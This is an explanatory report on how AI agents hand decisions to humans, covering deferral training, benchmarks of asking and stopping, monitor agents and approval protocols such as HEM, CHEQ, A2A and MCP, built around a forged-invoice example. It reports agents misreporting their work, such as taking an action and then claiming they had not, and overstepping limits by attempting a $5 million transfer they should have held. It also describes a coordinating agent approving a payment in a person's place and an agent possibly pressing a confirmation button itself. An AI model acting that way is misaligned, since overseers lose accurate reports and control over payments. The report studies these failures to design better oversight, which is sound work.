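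Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a practical training method. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train on cases that come with both the correct answer and the human's answer. The loss for each case, which training tries to make small, is

−log *p*(correct answer) − *h* · log *p*(defer),

where *h* is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. Because the probabilities must add up to one, "defer" competes with the ordinary answers, and it gains ground only on cases like those the human gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best possible deferral rule.

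A log of past handoffs contains the manager's decisions only on invoices that the agent sent her, so it can't show how well she would handle the rest. To measure that, the company would have to send her a random sample of routine invoices too and check her decisions. It would have to collect this data again for each new manager.

### Transfers to a human in τ-bench

Customer service agents often work under a written policy on when to hand over to a human. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The agent has a tool that transfers the customer to a human, and must use it if and only if its own actions can't handle the request. It should refuse requests that break the policy. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. It had only about a 25 per cent chance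 of completing the same retail task in all of eight attempts.

Those scores measure handoffs poorly, because the scoring checks only the final state of the database and, in some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain information. If the correct response is to refuse a refund, an agent can also pass by transferring the customer or doing nothing, since neither changes the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38 per cent on the airline tasks and 6 per cent on the retail tasks. In the airline results of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 per cent, but GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 30 per cent, lower than the do-nothing agent.

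*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as phone settings. It keeps the transfer tool, but according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the airline and retail scores still depend on the database and the information conveyed. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some τ-bench tasks remain unsolvable or have more than one valid outcome, even after revisions.

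It isn't always clear when a transfer is right. *XYEval* (2026) includes a τ²-bench conversation in which a customer demands to cancel a completed flight and receive compensation. The agent declines, noting that the policy forbids a refund, but transfers the customer when they insist on a supervisor. *XYEval* presents this as an agent giving in to pressure. But the original τ-bench airline policy requires a transfer when a customer wants to cancel a trip they have already partly flown. If that rule still applied, the agent's mistake was refusing at first instead of transferring the customer immediately. A company that wants to measure over-asking needs a policy precise enough to settle such cases.

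### Do agents ask when information is missing?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether agents ask for information they need. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. For instance, a task might require a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human supplies the missing fact if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

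These are the results for database tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

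On the programming tasks, the success rate fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent. The GPT models mostly asked too few questions. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were wasted. In 45 per cent of what Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

The fall in success rates overstates how badly agents ask for help, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that independently found each of four gaps 90 per cent of the time would still fail about a third of tasks. The share of gaps found is therefore a better measure of judgement, though agents still do poorly on it.

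*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 tasks, each in two almost identical versions. The agent should act in one version, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. On average, models were right in 81 per cent of the cases where they should act and 59 per cent of those where they should stop, and models that were good at acting were not reliably good at stopping.

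Two of the findings apply to the $48,000 invoice. Models did worst when evidence conflicted, as it does when a bank account doesn't match the vendor file, and got an average of 28 per cent of those pairs right. They were also no more likely to stop when the task would change something, such as by sending money, than when it only required a report. Three models tried to make a $5 million transfer that they should have held back, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

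Failing to notice the problem only partly explains why agents don't stop. Where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74 per cent of failures to stop came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. In 2.6 per cent of all runs that called for stopping, the agent took the action and then claimed it hadn't, which would mislead an overseer who read only the final message.

Language models generated the tasks, though three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs found 94 to 98 per cent of them well designed. Another model judged the replies, and each tested model attempted each task only once.

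Agents also need to know which questions matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, and withheld facts known only to an "operator". Because a solver can find the best plan, the researchers could calculate the value of each fact. They define it as the loss that remains if the agent picks the safest plan without knowing whether the fact holds:

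Δ = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if it is true).

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, Δ is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline matters but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. Across the benchmark, excluding GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, agents learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of similar-sounding facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but on 58 per cent of tasks its first plan was unworkable. On the larger problems, it asked 11 questions per task and still learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

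The test is hard on agents because the operator won't answer a general question such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful colleague would. But simulated operators are too helpful in another way. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at the problem without supplying the missing fact. An ordinary simulated operator did so in only 7 per cent of its replies. Tests that rely on simulated people may therefore overstate how easily an agent recovers once somebody objects.

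### Training a model to ask

Some of this behaviour could come from how developers reward models in training. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and nobody is available to answer questions. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing gets an average reward of *p*. Even when *p* is 1 per cent, that is more than the model would get by stopping.

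With a penalty *c* for wrong results, guessing instead earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). To make the model stop whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure, *c* has to be 9. For the 99.96 per cent threshold in the invoice example, it has to be about 2,400. If somebody does answer questions and asking carries no penalty, a reward for completion alone has the opposite fault, because the model has no reason not to ask about everything. A sensible reward therefore penalizes both errors and questions.

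Trinh and colleagues tried a reward based only on the questions a model asks. The model earns 0.3 for each question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also earns the share of gaps it has found. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question with probability *p* of finding a new gap raises the expected reward when 0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 15 per cent. A model could waste five questions out of six and still come out ahead, so a company with a busy accounts manager would want a larger penalty.

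Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, was trained on 120 tasks in each of the two domains and tested on 30 others. It found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more tasks, even though it was not rewarded for completing them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. But 30 tasks is a small test, and the simulated human always knew the answer.

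*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes rewarding a question by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, so no one has to list the gaps in advance. However, some answers, like the return time of vehicle 2, are informative but don't affect the decision. The proposal tries to account for this by having the agent ask only when it also expects the answer to improve its later tool use.

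Newer models aren't always better at stopping. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions and found that the Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. Different training rewards could explain this, but the companies' rewards aren't public and other explanations are possible.

### A second agent that watches the first

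If a model is a poor judge of its own work, a separate monitor might do better. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes a second, smaller agent whose only job is to predict when the main agent will fail and then hand the task to a person, with a summary of what the main agent tried and why it stopped. The monitor follows fixed rules and steps in when the main agent repeats the same call (for example, three times), when a step takes unusually long, or when the task looks too complex or too risky.

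Xu reports a success rate of 83.6 per cent over 517 runs with the monitor, compared with 75.8 per cent over 512 runs without it. But the monitor handed over only three tasks, and only one of those succeeded. At the success rate without the monitor, 517 runs would have produced about 392 successes, roughly 40 fewer than the 432 the monitored agent achieved. One successful handoff can't account for that difference, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. Xu's results do not show what it was.

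The "agent" in the experiment was probably a short script that imitated one. An average run took 10 millionths of a second without the monitor and 123 millionths with it, far less time than a call to a language model takes. Xu also acknowledges that the study covered only a single, predefined kind of failure. The paper sketches a reasonable design but provides almost no evidence that it works.

The rules would help with an agent stuck in a loop, but probably not with the forged invoice. The complexity rule might catch the invoice, but someone would first have to specify how the monitor recognises a risky task, which is the original problem.

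A monitor that looks for mistakes in the work itself seems more promising. Kaddour and colleagues got their best-calibrated estimates when they told the model to treat the assessment as a search for bugs. For invoices, a second model could receive the documents and the proposed payment, with instructions to find a reason not to pay. The second model adds nothing if the same convincing email fools both, so the company would have to test the pair on forgeries that the first model had missed. It would also have to count how many genuine invoices the second model held up.

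## How does control pass to the human and back?

After a rule or a model flags the $48,000 invoice, software has to hold the payment, ask the accounts manager what to do and carry out her decision. Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) covers the whole sequence, from the trigger to the agent's return to work. The other protocols in this section each cover part of it. This section describes version 04 of the HEM draft, from June 2026.

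### One invoice through HEM

HEM puts the pause in the runtime. The runtime keeps a record of each thing the agent may change, such as this invoice, and of the states it can be in, such as "matched" or "paid". The agent has to ask the runtime for every change, and the runtime checks the request against rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. A rule for the invoice might look like this:

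```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
when {
  context.hem_required == true &&
  !context.human_approval_present
};
```

This forbids the payment if a person has to approve it and nobody has. The company's own software would set the first condition to true when the bank account differs from the last verified one and the amount exceeds $5,000. The handoff then runs as follows:

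1. The agent asks the runtime to move the invoice from "matched" to "paid". It declares its goal, the action it wants and how confident it is.
2. The runtime finds that the payment lacks a required approval. It starts a handoff instead of refusing outright, and the session goes from "inactive" to "pending".
3. The runtime writes a request to the manager, signs it cryptographically and sends it. The agent can't see the request, which contains people's contact details.
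4. While the session is pending, the runtime rejects every change the agent attempts, including changes that the policy would normally permit. The agent can still read records and make plans.
5. The manager replies with a decision, signed with her own key. The runtime checks the signature and confirms that she is on the list of people who may decide this case.
6. If she approves, the runtime checks the payment against the policy again.
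7. If the policy permits the payment, the runtime makes it. The session becomes "resolved" and then "inactive", and the agent carries on.

Two further states apply when nobody answers.

The signature in step 3 lets the manager's software detect whether somebody altered the request on the way, for example to show the old account number. But HEM also permits sending requests through ordinary messaging apps that can't check signatures, which leaves the last stage of delivery unprotected.

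The block in step 4 applies to the whole session. An agent that handles 200 invoices in one session would have to stop paying all of them while the manager considers this one, unless the company gave each invoice its own session. Another passage treats each record's pending state as independent, which would let the agent keep paying the other invoices, but the blocking rule makes no exception for them. The block also doesn't stop a colleague from paying the invoice under review on the bank's website.

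Anyone who can set off a trigger can freeze work, so Sato requires a limit on how often an agent may start handoffs by declaring doubt. The draft doesn't specify what happens when an honest agent reaches the limit. Letting its next doubtful payment through would skip the human review that the handoff is meant to provide.

### HEM's ten triggers

The agent's request to pay is only one way to enter the pending state. Sato defines ten classes of trigger, and the class determines what the overseer may decide. "Budget" here means the computing resources available to the agent, such as the amount of text its model may process.

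| Class | What starts the handoff | What the overseer may decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A policy requires human approval | Approve, with or without constraints; redirect; terminate; defer |
| 2 | The agent declares that it needs a human | The same |
| 3 | A monitored state, value or pattern of events reaches a set threshold | The same |
| 4 | The wider assignment has been suspended or abandoned, or has failed | Terminate, defer, or redirect to clean-up work |
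| 5 | The laws of two jurisdictions conflict and no action satisfies both | Terminate, defer or redirect |
| 6 | The agent comes across evidence of an "absolute harm", as a companion draft defines it | Terminate, or redirect to a report to the authorities |
| 7 | The agent comes across evidence of illegal activity | Terminate or redirect; approve only if the evidence is merely suspicious |
| 8 | Before work starts, its estimated cost exceeds the budget | Approve up to a stopping point, add budget, defer or deny |
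| 9 | Work has used most of the budget (80 per cent by default) | Approve up to a stopping point, add budget, terminate or defer |
| 10 | The budget has run out | Add budget, terminate or defer |

Some triggers don't stop the agent immediately. A class 3 threshold can be set to notify people without blocking anything, and under class 9 the agent continues until the next natural stopping point.

The forged invoice could fall under class 1, because a policy covers it, or under class 7, because invoice fraud is illegal. The runtime checks the classes in order and stops at the first match, so class 1 applies and the manager may approve the payment. If the company had no such policy and the runtime graded the evidence of fraud as "probable", HEM would reject her approval, even if she had phoned the supplier and learned that the new account was genuine. She could only end the session or start a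 report to the authorities. Restricting an overseer's choices therefore prevents her from correcting false alarms as well as from approving crimes.

HEM allows for overconfident agents by not making every handoff depend on the agent declaring doubt. Declared doubt is enough to start a handoff under class 2, but the runtime must not require it for classes 6 to 10. If one of the runtime's own triggers fires when the agent has declared no doubt, the runtime records the discrepancy. A company could use these records to see which kinds of problem its agent fails to notice, although a discrepancy doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, since some triggers are false alarms.

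This works well for a budget counter. Classes 6 and 7 require detecting evidence of harm or crime, and Sato leaves the method to the implementer. If a language model does the detecting, the trigger again depends on a model's judgement.

### What the manager can decide

| Decision | What the runtime does | A use for it in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Checks the policy again and acts if the policy permits | Pay the new account |
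| Approve with constraints | Adds the overseer's conditions to that check; they can expire | Pay, provided the amount is no more than $48,000 |
| Redirect | Checks a different action against the policy and carries that out instead | Mark the invoice as disputed |
| Terminate | Revokes the agent's authorization and closes the session; the overseer must give a safety reason | Stop an agent that has been taken in by a forged email |
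| Defer | Extends the waiting time, once per person | Wait for the supplier to return a call |
| Approve with payment | Adds to the agent's budget; valid only for classes 8 to 10 | None, since it doesn't pay suppliers |

HEM easily handles two of the choices that the invoice agent's rules gave the manager: paying the new account and holding for a phone check. Paying the old account would be a redirect, but a redirect contains only an action's name and a description, with no field for an account number. The company would have to define "pay the last verified account" as a separate action.

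For an ordinary policy trigger, HEM doesn't let the manager simply refuse. To turn down the payment, she must either give the agent something else to do or end its session, which is drastic if the agent has done nothing wrong. HEM also has no takeover option. She could end the session and handle the case herself, but the agent could not then resume where it stopped.

### Why an approval can still fail

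Under HEM, a human approval never overrides the policy. If the manager approves the payment but the second policy check forbids it, the payment is not made. Sato argues that whether an action is appropriate in the circumstances and whether it is permitted at all are separate questions, and that different people have the authority to answer them.

If the company forbids payments to suppliers under investigation for fraud, an investigator might add this supplier to the list while the request is waiting on the manager's phone. The manager then approves the payment without knowing about the investigation, but checking the policy again after her approval blocks it. This second check would also limit the damage if someone had stolen the manager's key, since the thief could approve only what the policy already allows.

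The drawback is that a badly written rule can block a legitimate payment even after the person closest to the case has examined and approved it. Someone with authority over the policy then has to change it, which could take longer than the supplier is willing to wait. This seems acceptable for routine payments. It might not be in an emergency, and a company would need a separate procedure for exceptions, with its own approver.

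HEM leaves two practical gaps here. First, when the policy blocks an approved payment, HEM requires the runtime to notify the agent but not the manager, who may believe that the supplier has been paid. Second, the rule shown earlier forbids the payment while "human_approval_present" is false. The runtime presumably sets it to true once the manager approves, but the instructions for handling an approval omit this step. A developer who followed them literally could build a system in which the rule that sent the payment to the manager still blocks it after she approves.

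### HEM's standing

HEM is one author's proposal and no IETF group has adopted it. Version 04 was due to expire on 10 December 2026, but Sato replaced it with version 07, dated 5 September 2026, which expires on 5 March 2027. Version 07 keeps the ten trigger classes and adds ten kinds of interaction between the runtime and the overseer, such as asking for clarification before acting. The text still seems to be unsettled, as version 06 had to restore several sections whose content had gone missing from version 05.

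Version 04 is also inconsistent. The introduction counts five trigger classes, the draft defines ten, and some passages refer to an eleventh. The runtime must accept only five types of decision, but the draft describes six, and the abstract of version 07 also counts six. The six don't include "deny", which class 8 allows. These inconsistencies matter because developers are meant to build compatible systems from the text. A developer who took the limit of five literally might build a runtime that rejects "approve with payment", and an agent that had run out of budget could then only be terminated or deferred.

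HEM also relies on Sato's companion drafts for the agent's declaration of intent, the audit record and the list of absolute prohibitions. Sato mentions a guest-messaging agent from his own project that delivers requests through WhatsApp and LINE, but he reports no tests of HEM, so the draft doesn't show how well it works with real agents or managers.

### CHEQ: confirmation at the service

HEM protects the $48,000 only if every route to the money passes through the company's runtime. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, put the pause at the service that receives the request, such as the bank. For the invoice, it would work like this:

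1. The agent asks the bank to make the payment. The bank recognises that the caller is an agent, for example from the account it uses to log in.
2. The bank's settings require confirmation for payments to new accounts. The bank replies that it has accepted the request but not completed it, and includes three web addresses.
3. The agent's software keeps one address, where the result will appear, and passes the others to the manager's browser.
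4. The manager logs in to a confirmation server, which the bank or a third party runs. That server fetches a signed description of the payment from the bank, including the account number and the amount, and shows it to her.
5. If she accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the description to the bank, which makes the payment. The agent finds the outcome at the address it kept.

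HEM and CHEQ both impose a pause on the agent, HEM in the company's runtime and CHEQ at the bank. In the July 2025 text of CHEQ, the bank's settings determine when confirmation is necessary, and the agent can't skip it because the bank won't pay without it. Sato draws a less useful contrast, describing HEM as a pause that the runtime imposes, which is fair, and CHEQ as a confirmation that the agent chooses to request, which doesn't fit the July text. Sato cites an October revision of CHEQ, but its abstract is almost the same.

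CHEQ also lets the manager see the account number that the bank is about to use, rather than rely on the agent's description, which might be mistaken. The service can collect sensitive details from her directly. For example, she could phone the supplier to confirm the account number, then type it into the bank's own page, so the language model would never handle it.

But CHEQ leaves out much of what HEM covers. The manager can only accept or reject, with no deadline, no deputy and no field for her reasons. The request goes to the agent's user, so if a junior clerk had started the agent, the clerk would confirm. Rosenberg and colleagues also treat a successful login as sufficient evidence of who is confirming, and do not check that the user is human. An agent working in the manager's browser, where she is already logged in, might be able to press the button itself. Requiring a fingerprint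 or a separate device would make that much harder.

Rosenberg and colleagues last revised the proposal in October 2025, and it has since expired. The format of the signatures was still undecided in the July text.

### A2A: a chain of paused agents

Both protocols are simplest when one agent deals with one person. If a coordinating agent has delegated the invoice to a payment agent, the payment agent may have no connection to the manager. A2A, the protocol for work between agents, handles this through task states, and version 1.0 has two in which a task is interrupted. In "input required", the task waits for something from the client, meaning whoever assigned it. In "authorization required", it waits for authorization that the agent lacks, such as a credential.

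The payment agent marks its task "input required" and asks its client, the coordinating agent, whether to pay the new account. If the coordinator can't answer, it puts its own task into the same state and passes the question to its client. Eventually the question reaches an application that a person is using. The answer travels back down the chain, and each agent resumes its task when it receives a reply.

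These states don't require a person to answer, though. "Input required" means that the client must reply, and the coordinator is a client. If it decides that the supplier looks trustworthy and replies "approved", the payment agent can't tell this from the manager's decision. The question can also change as it moves up the chain. When Sun and colleagues tested notes between agents, unresolved approvals often turned into formalities, and a manager who receives a softened question may approve something she would otherwise have refused. A2A also doesn't define who has authority over payments or how long a task may stay interrupted.

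One remedy, suggested by Rosenberg and colleagues, is to pass CHEQ's web addresses back through A2A to the user. The manager would then open the bank's description of the payment herself, and her signed confirmation would go to the bank without passing through any agent. HEM handles chains within one organization by having the runtime notify the coordinating agent of a pause. Sato leaves open how a handoff should cross from one organization to another, but names an existing system for exchanging security alerts as a candidate.

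### MCP: the tool asks, and the agent calls again

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, recently changed how a tool can ask for something in the middle of a call. Previously, a tool could send its own request to the agent's software while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). The specification of 28 July 2026 no longer supports this (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*).

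Now the tool ends the call with a result marked "input required". The result contains the tool's questions and a token, a piece of text that only the tool needs to understand. The agent's software collects the answers, then repeats the call with the same inputs, plus the answers and the token. For the invoice, the payment tool would return "Pay $48,000 to a new account?" instead of paying. Once the manager approved, the software would call the tool again and the payment would go ahead.

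This suits handoffs that take hours, since no program has to keep running or hold a connection open. The software can save the token, shut down, and let another machine make the second call. But the second call runs the tool from the beginning, so the tool should ask for confirmation before it does anything lasting. For example, a tool that drafts a payment in the bank's system before asking will create a second draft when the answer arrives.

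The agent's software holds the token in the meantime and could alter it. The specification therefore requires the tool's server to detect tampering whenever the token could affect something important, such as an authorization. The official toolkit for Python, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains, encrypts the token and ties it to four things:

- the name of the tool and its exact inputs
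- the logged-in user, if the toolkit can identify one
- the wording of the question, for questions that the toolkit itself manages
- a time window, ten minutes by default for each round of questions

If the agent changes the account number before the second call, the inputs no longer match and the server rejects the call. Developers need to adjust some defaults for slow decisions. The manager has four hours to answer, so a ten-minute window would make her reply useless. The default encryption key also disappears when the server restarts, and the process has to start over.

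In MCP, the agent's software decides where answers come from. It passes each question to a function the developer wrote, which can show the question to a person or answer it in code. In the toolkit's own example, the function automatically accepts and fills in a region for a database. That is harmless in a demonstration, but the same code would also approve a request for $48,000. A tool that needs a person's approval should therefore require proof of it, such as the manager's signature.

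### Resuming without paying twice

The most expensive simple mistake after an approval is to pay twice. HEM makes this possible because one section requires the runtime to carry out the approved action if the policy permits it, while another allows the agent to repeat its original action after an approval. If a developer implements both, the runtime pays $48,000 and the agent then asks to pay it again. A carefully designed set of states would catch this, because an invoice that is already "paid" can't move from "matched" to "paid". But it wouldn't help if the bank made the payment and its reply got lost, because the runtime would still list the invoice as unpaid.

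The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that identifies the payment. The runtime creates the key when it first holds the payment and includes the same key in every attempt. The bank records the keys it receives, and if it gets one it has already handled, it returns the earlier result and moves no money. This fails if the software makes a new key for each attempt, or if the bank deletes old keys before the runtime retries. MCP's token can't replace the key, because none of the four checks in the Python toolkit limits the token to a single use.

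A key can't detect that a colleague has paid the invoice by hand, because the colleague's payment has no key or a different one. The runtime can detect this if everyone who pays invoices uses the same record. Before sending any money, the runtime changes the invoice from "unpaid" to "paying" in a single step that succeeds only if the invoice is still "unpaid". If the colleague has already changed the status, the step fails and the runtime stops. A colleague who pays on the bank's website without updating the record will still cause a double payment, so the company has to forbid that or check the bank's list of recent payments.

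### Approving one thing and doing another

The manager approves a payment of $48,000 to one account, but by the time the agent resumes, the queued payment is for $84,000 or goes to a different account. An attacker might have changed it, or the model might have planned its next step again after the pause and produced different inputs that nobody intended.

The remedy is to attach the approval to the exact action. The runtime computes a fingerprint from the supplier, account, amount, currency and invoice number. This is a short code that changes if any of those details changes. The runtime stores the fingerprint with the request, computes it again before paying, and asks the manager again if the two differ. MCP's toolkit does this for a tool's inputs. In CHEQ, the signatures cover the description of the payment. Okutomi's overlay would also bind each change to the request that authorized it,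 but it is a deliberately incomplete design note and doesn't specify how.

HEM is weaker here because the manager's signature covers only the request number, her identity, the type of decision and the time. It does not cover the account, the amount, any conditions she has added, or the action she has chosen in a redirect. Someone who could alter her reply on its way to the runtime might change "mark as disputed" to "pay", and the signature would still be valid. The signature ought to reveal such a change, although the policy check might still catch it.

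A similar problem arises when a second trigger fires while the manager is reading. HEM adds the new information to the open request and resends it under the same number. If her approval arrives a few seconds later, the runtime can't determine which version she had read. Including a fingerprint of the request in her signature would identify the version.

A fingerprint protects only the data included in it. Suppose the tool's inputs are "supplier 212, $48,000", and the tool looks up the account in the vendor file when it pays. Someone who edits the vendor file after the approval can redirect the money without changing the fingerprint. To prevent this, the runtime has to look up the account before it asks for approval, show the manager the account number, and include that number in the fingerprint. Including too much can cause repeated questions. According to MCP's documentation, a question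 that contains a timestamp or a live exchange rate is worded differently each time, so the server treats every answer as out of date and keeps asking until it reaches a limit.

### When the facts have gone stale

Sometimes the action stays the same but the reasons for it no longer hold. The supplier might cancel the invoice while the request is waiting, or the bank might report the new account as fraudulent. The manager may also have changed jobs since she approved the request and no longer have authority over payments.

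HEM's second policy check catches such changes if a rule covers them and the runtime has up-to-date information. The runtime also monitors the agent's wider assignment and ends the session if somebody has suspended or abandoned it. Neither check can detect a change in something only the manager knows. For example, she may have approved because the supplier confirmed the account by phone, and an hour later the supplier may call her back to say that its email has been hacked.

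So the request should list the facts the decision depends on, and the runtime should check them again just before it pays. For this invoice, the facts might be that it is unpaid and unaltered, that nobody has reported the account, and that the manager still has the authority to approve the amount. An approval should also expire, so that an old one can't release money after circumstances have changed in ways nobody listed. HEM lets an overseer set an expiry time for her conditions, but under one passage, a payment made after that time is judged without them. If a condition limited the amount, the approval could become looser when that condition expired. It would be safer for the whole approval to expire.

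The agent should ask again only if a changed fact could change the decision, which is the test Tang and colleagues applied to questions. Asking again after every change would bring back over-asking. For example, the manager's decision would be the same if the supplier had corrected its postal address.

Put together, the steps after an approval could look like this:

```
WHEN the manager approves request R
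CHECK    that the signature is hers and covers this version of R
COMPARE  the payment now waiting with the fingerprint in R
         if they differ, ask her again
RECHECK  the policy, the expiry time and the facts listed in R
         if the policy forbids the payment, stop and tell her
         if R has expired or a listed fact has changed, ask her again
CHANGE   the invoice from "unpaid" to "paying" in a single step
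         if it is no longer "unpaid", stop
SEND     the payment with R's idempotency key
         if no reply comes, send it again with the same key
CHANGE   the invoice to "paid", and tell the agent and the manager
```

The runtime checks the facts after the manager approves the request, because a check made when she opened it would miss everything that happened while she was on the phone to the supplier. The last line reports the outcome to the agent, which might otherwise try to pay again. If the runtime crashes halfway, the invoice stays at "paying". When the runtime restarts, it can safely send the payment again with the same key, provided the bank supports such keys. If the bank doesn't, a person has to find out whether the money has gone before anyone tries again.

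## What should happen while the agent waits, and if nobody answers?

Holding the $48,000 payment is fairly safe because the money stays in the company's account. Some tasks are more dangerous to interrupt. Suppose an agent is migrating the company's 10,000 supplier records to a new database. It has copied 6,000 records and switched the payment software to the new database when a trigger fires. If the runtime blocks every change, nobody can pay the other 4,000 suppliers until a person replies.

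Letting the agent finish can also be wrong. If the trigger fired because the agent is copying account numbers into the wrong column, every further record adds to the damage. The specification therefore has to state when the agent must stop and at which points in the task it may stop.

### Safe waiting states

A safe waiting state is one in which the system can remain for much longer than anyone expects without serious harm. In a migration, this depends on the order of the steps. A more careful plan would keep the old database in use until the new one was complete:

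| Last step completed | What happens if the agent waits here |
|---|---|
| Create the new database | Nothing changes for anyone |
| Copy some of the records | Payments still use the old database, and the copy slowly goes out of date |
| Copy and check all the records | The same |
| Block edits to the old database and copy the last changes | Nobody can update a supplier's details |
| Switch the payment software to the new database and allow edits again | Payments work, and the company can still switch back |
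| Delete the old database | Payments work, but there is no easy way back |

A long wait is a problem only after the fourth step. If the switch needs approval, the agent should ask before it blocks edits, so that the block lasts minutes instead of hours.

A program can group database changes into a transaction, so that the database applies either all of them or none. If a trigger fires halfway through, the runtime can cancel the transaction and the database undoes the partial work. Leaving the transaction open for four hours would be a mistake, since it may lock records that other people need. Transactions also can't recall an email or reverse a payment that has already reached another bank.

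HEM makes no allowance for any of this in an ordinary handoff. When a policy requires approval or the agent declares doubt, the runtime rejects every change from then on, including one that would point the payment software back at the old database. HEM checks its monitored thresholds after each completed change, so they can't interrupt a single change but can stop a series between any two changes. The overseer can redirect the agent to clean-up work, but only once she answers. A company using HEM could define steps four and five as one action, which the runtime would then permit or hold as a whole.

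While the agent waits, it can check who has been notified and how much time remains. In version 05, Sato also requires the agent to send all communication to the overseer through the runtime during the wait, so that it can't argue its case in a private message.

### Stopping points and budgets

HEM uses stopping points when an agent is running out of budget. While planning a task, the agent declares "natural breakpoints", where the work so far is useful by itself, and the runtime registers them.

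In Sato's example, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and email it to all the user's clients. The agent has 45,000 tokens left (tokens are the units of text a model processes). The research would be complete at 40,000 tokens, the report at 60,000 and the emails at about 95,000. If the company has turned on this check, the runtime prompts the user before any work starts to choose between getting the research alone, paying for a larger budget, or waiting seven hours until the budget resets. The runtime recommends the research alone. This leaves 5,000 tokens unused, but they would cover only a quarter of the report.

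When the agent has used 80 per cent of its budget, the runtime sends a request for a decision but lets the agent continue to the next stopping point. The agent stops there whether or not anyone has replied. When the budget runs out, the runtime halts the agent immediately, even if the next stopping point is one step away.

The warning is only useful if the last 20 per cent of the budget is enough to reach the next stopping point. Suppose the same job starts with 90,000 tokens and no initial check. The warning comes at 72,000, when the agent is already sending emails, but the next stopping point is at 95,000, so the budget runs out first. If each email uses the same number of tokens, about six in seven clients have received theirs by then, and the user has to work out which ones.

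To avoid this, the runtime could check at every stopping point whether the remaining token budget covers the next stretch of work. At 60,000 tokens, it would stop with the report finished, because 30,000 tokens would be left and the next stretch would need 35,000. The agent could also declare a stopping point after each email and keep a list of the clients it has contacted.

The hard halt is useful, though, because the agent declares its own stopping points. If it could always overspend to reach the next one, it could escape the limit by declaring them far apart. A company could instead reserve some of the budget for clean-up and let the agent spend it only on steps that a person has approved in advance. For a migration, a person should also check the stopping points, since an agent that misjudges its own work may also be wrong about where it can safely stop.

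### Fallbacks

If an overseer doesn't answer in time, HEM's runtime applies a fallback that the company must have chosen beforehand. There are four:

| Fallback | What the runtime does | Effect on the invoice | Effect on a half-finished migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the next person | Sends the request to the next name on a list | The finance director decides | The wait continues |
| Suspend | Freezes the work until someone resolves it by hand | The money stays put and the supplier waits | It stays half-finished |
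| End the session | Revokes the agent's authorization and applies a prepared closing step | The money stays put and someone else must take up the case | It depends on the closing step |
| Approve automatically | Carries out the action if the policy permits | The supplier, or the forger, gets $48,000 | The agent continues, rightly or wrongly |

If someone doesn't answer, the runtime by default asks the next person on the list. If a message fails to arrive, the runtime moves to the next name immediately. After the last name, it may only suspend the work or end the session, and it suspends the work unless the company has chosen otherwise.

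Suspending the payment suits the invoice case, but the draft sets no deadline for recovery and names nobody to carry it out. A suspended payment could sit unnoticed until the supplier complains. If the session is ended instead, and no other session is working on the same assignment, the runtime also starts to revoke authority for the whole assignment, so one unanswered message could stop the company's invoice processing.

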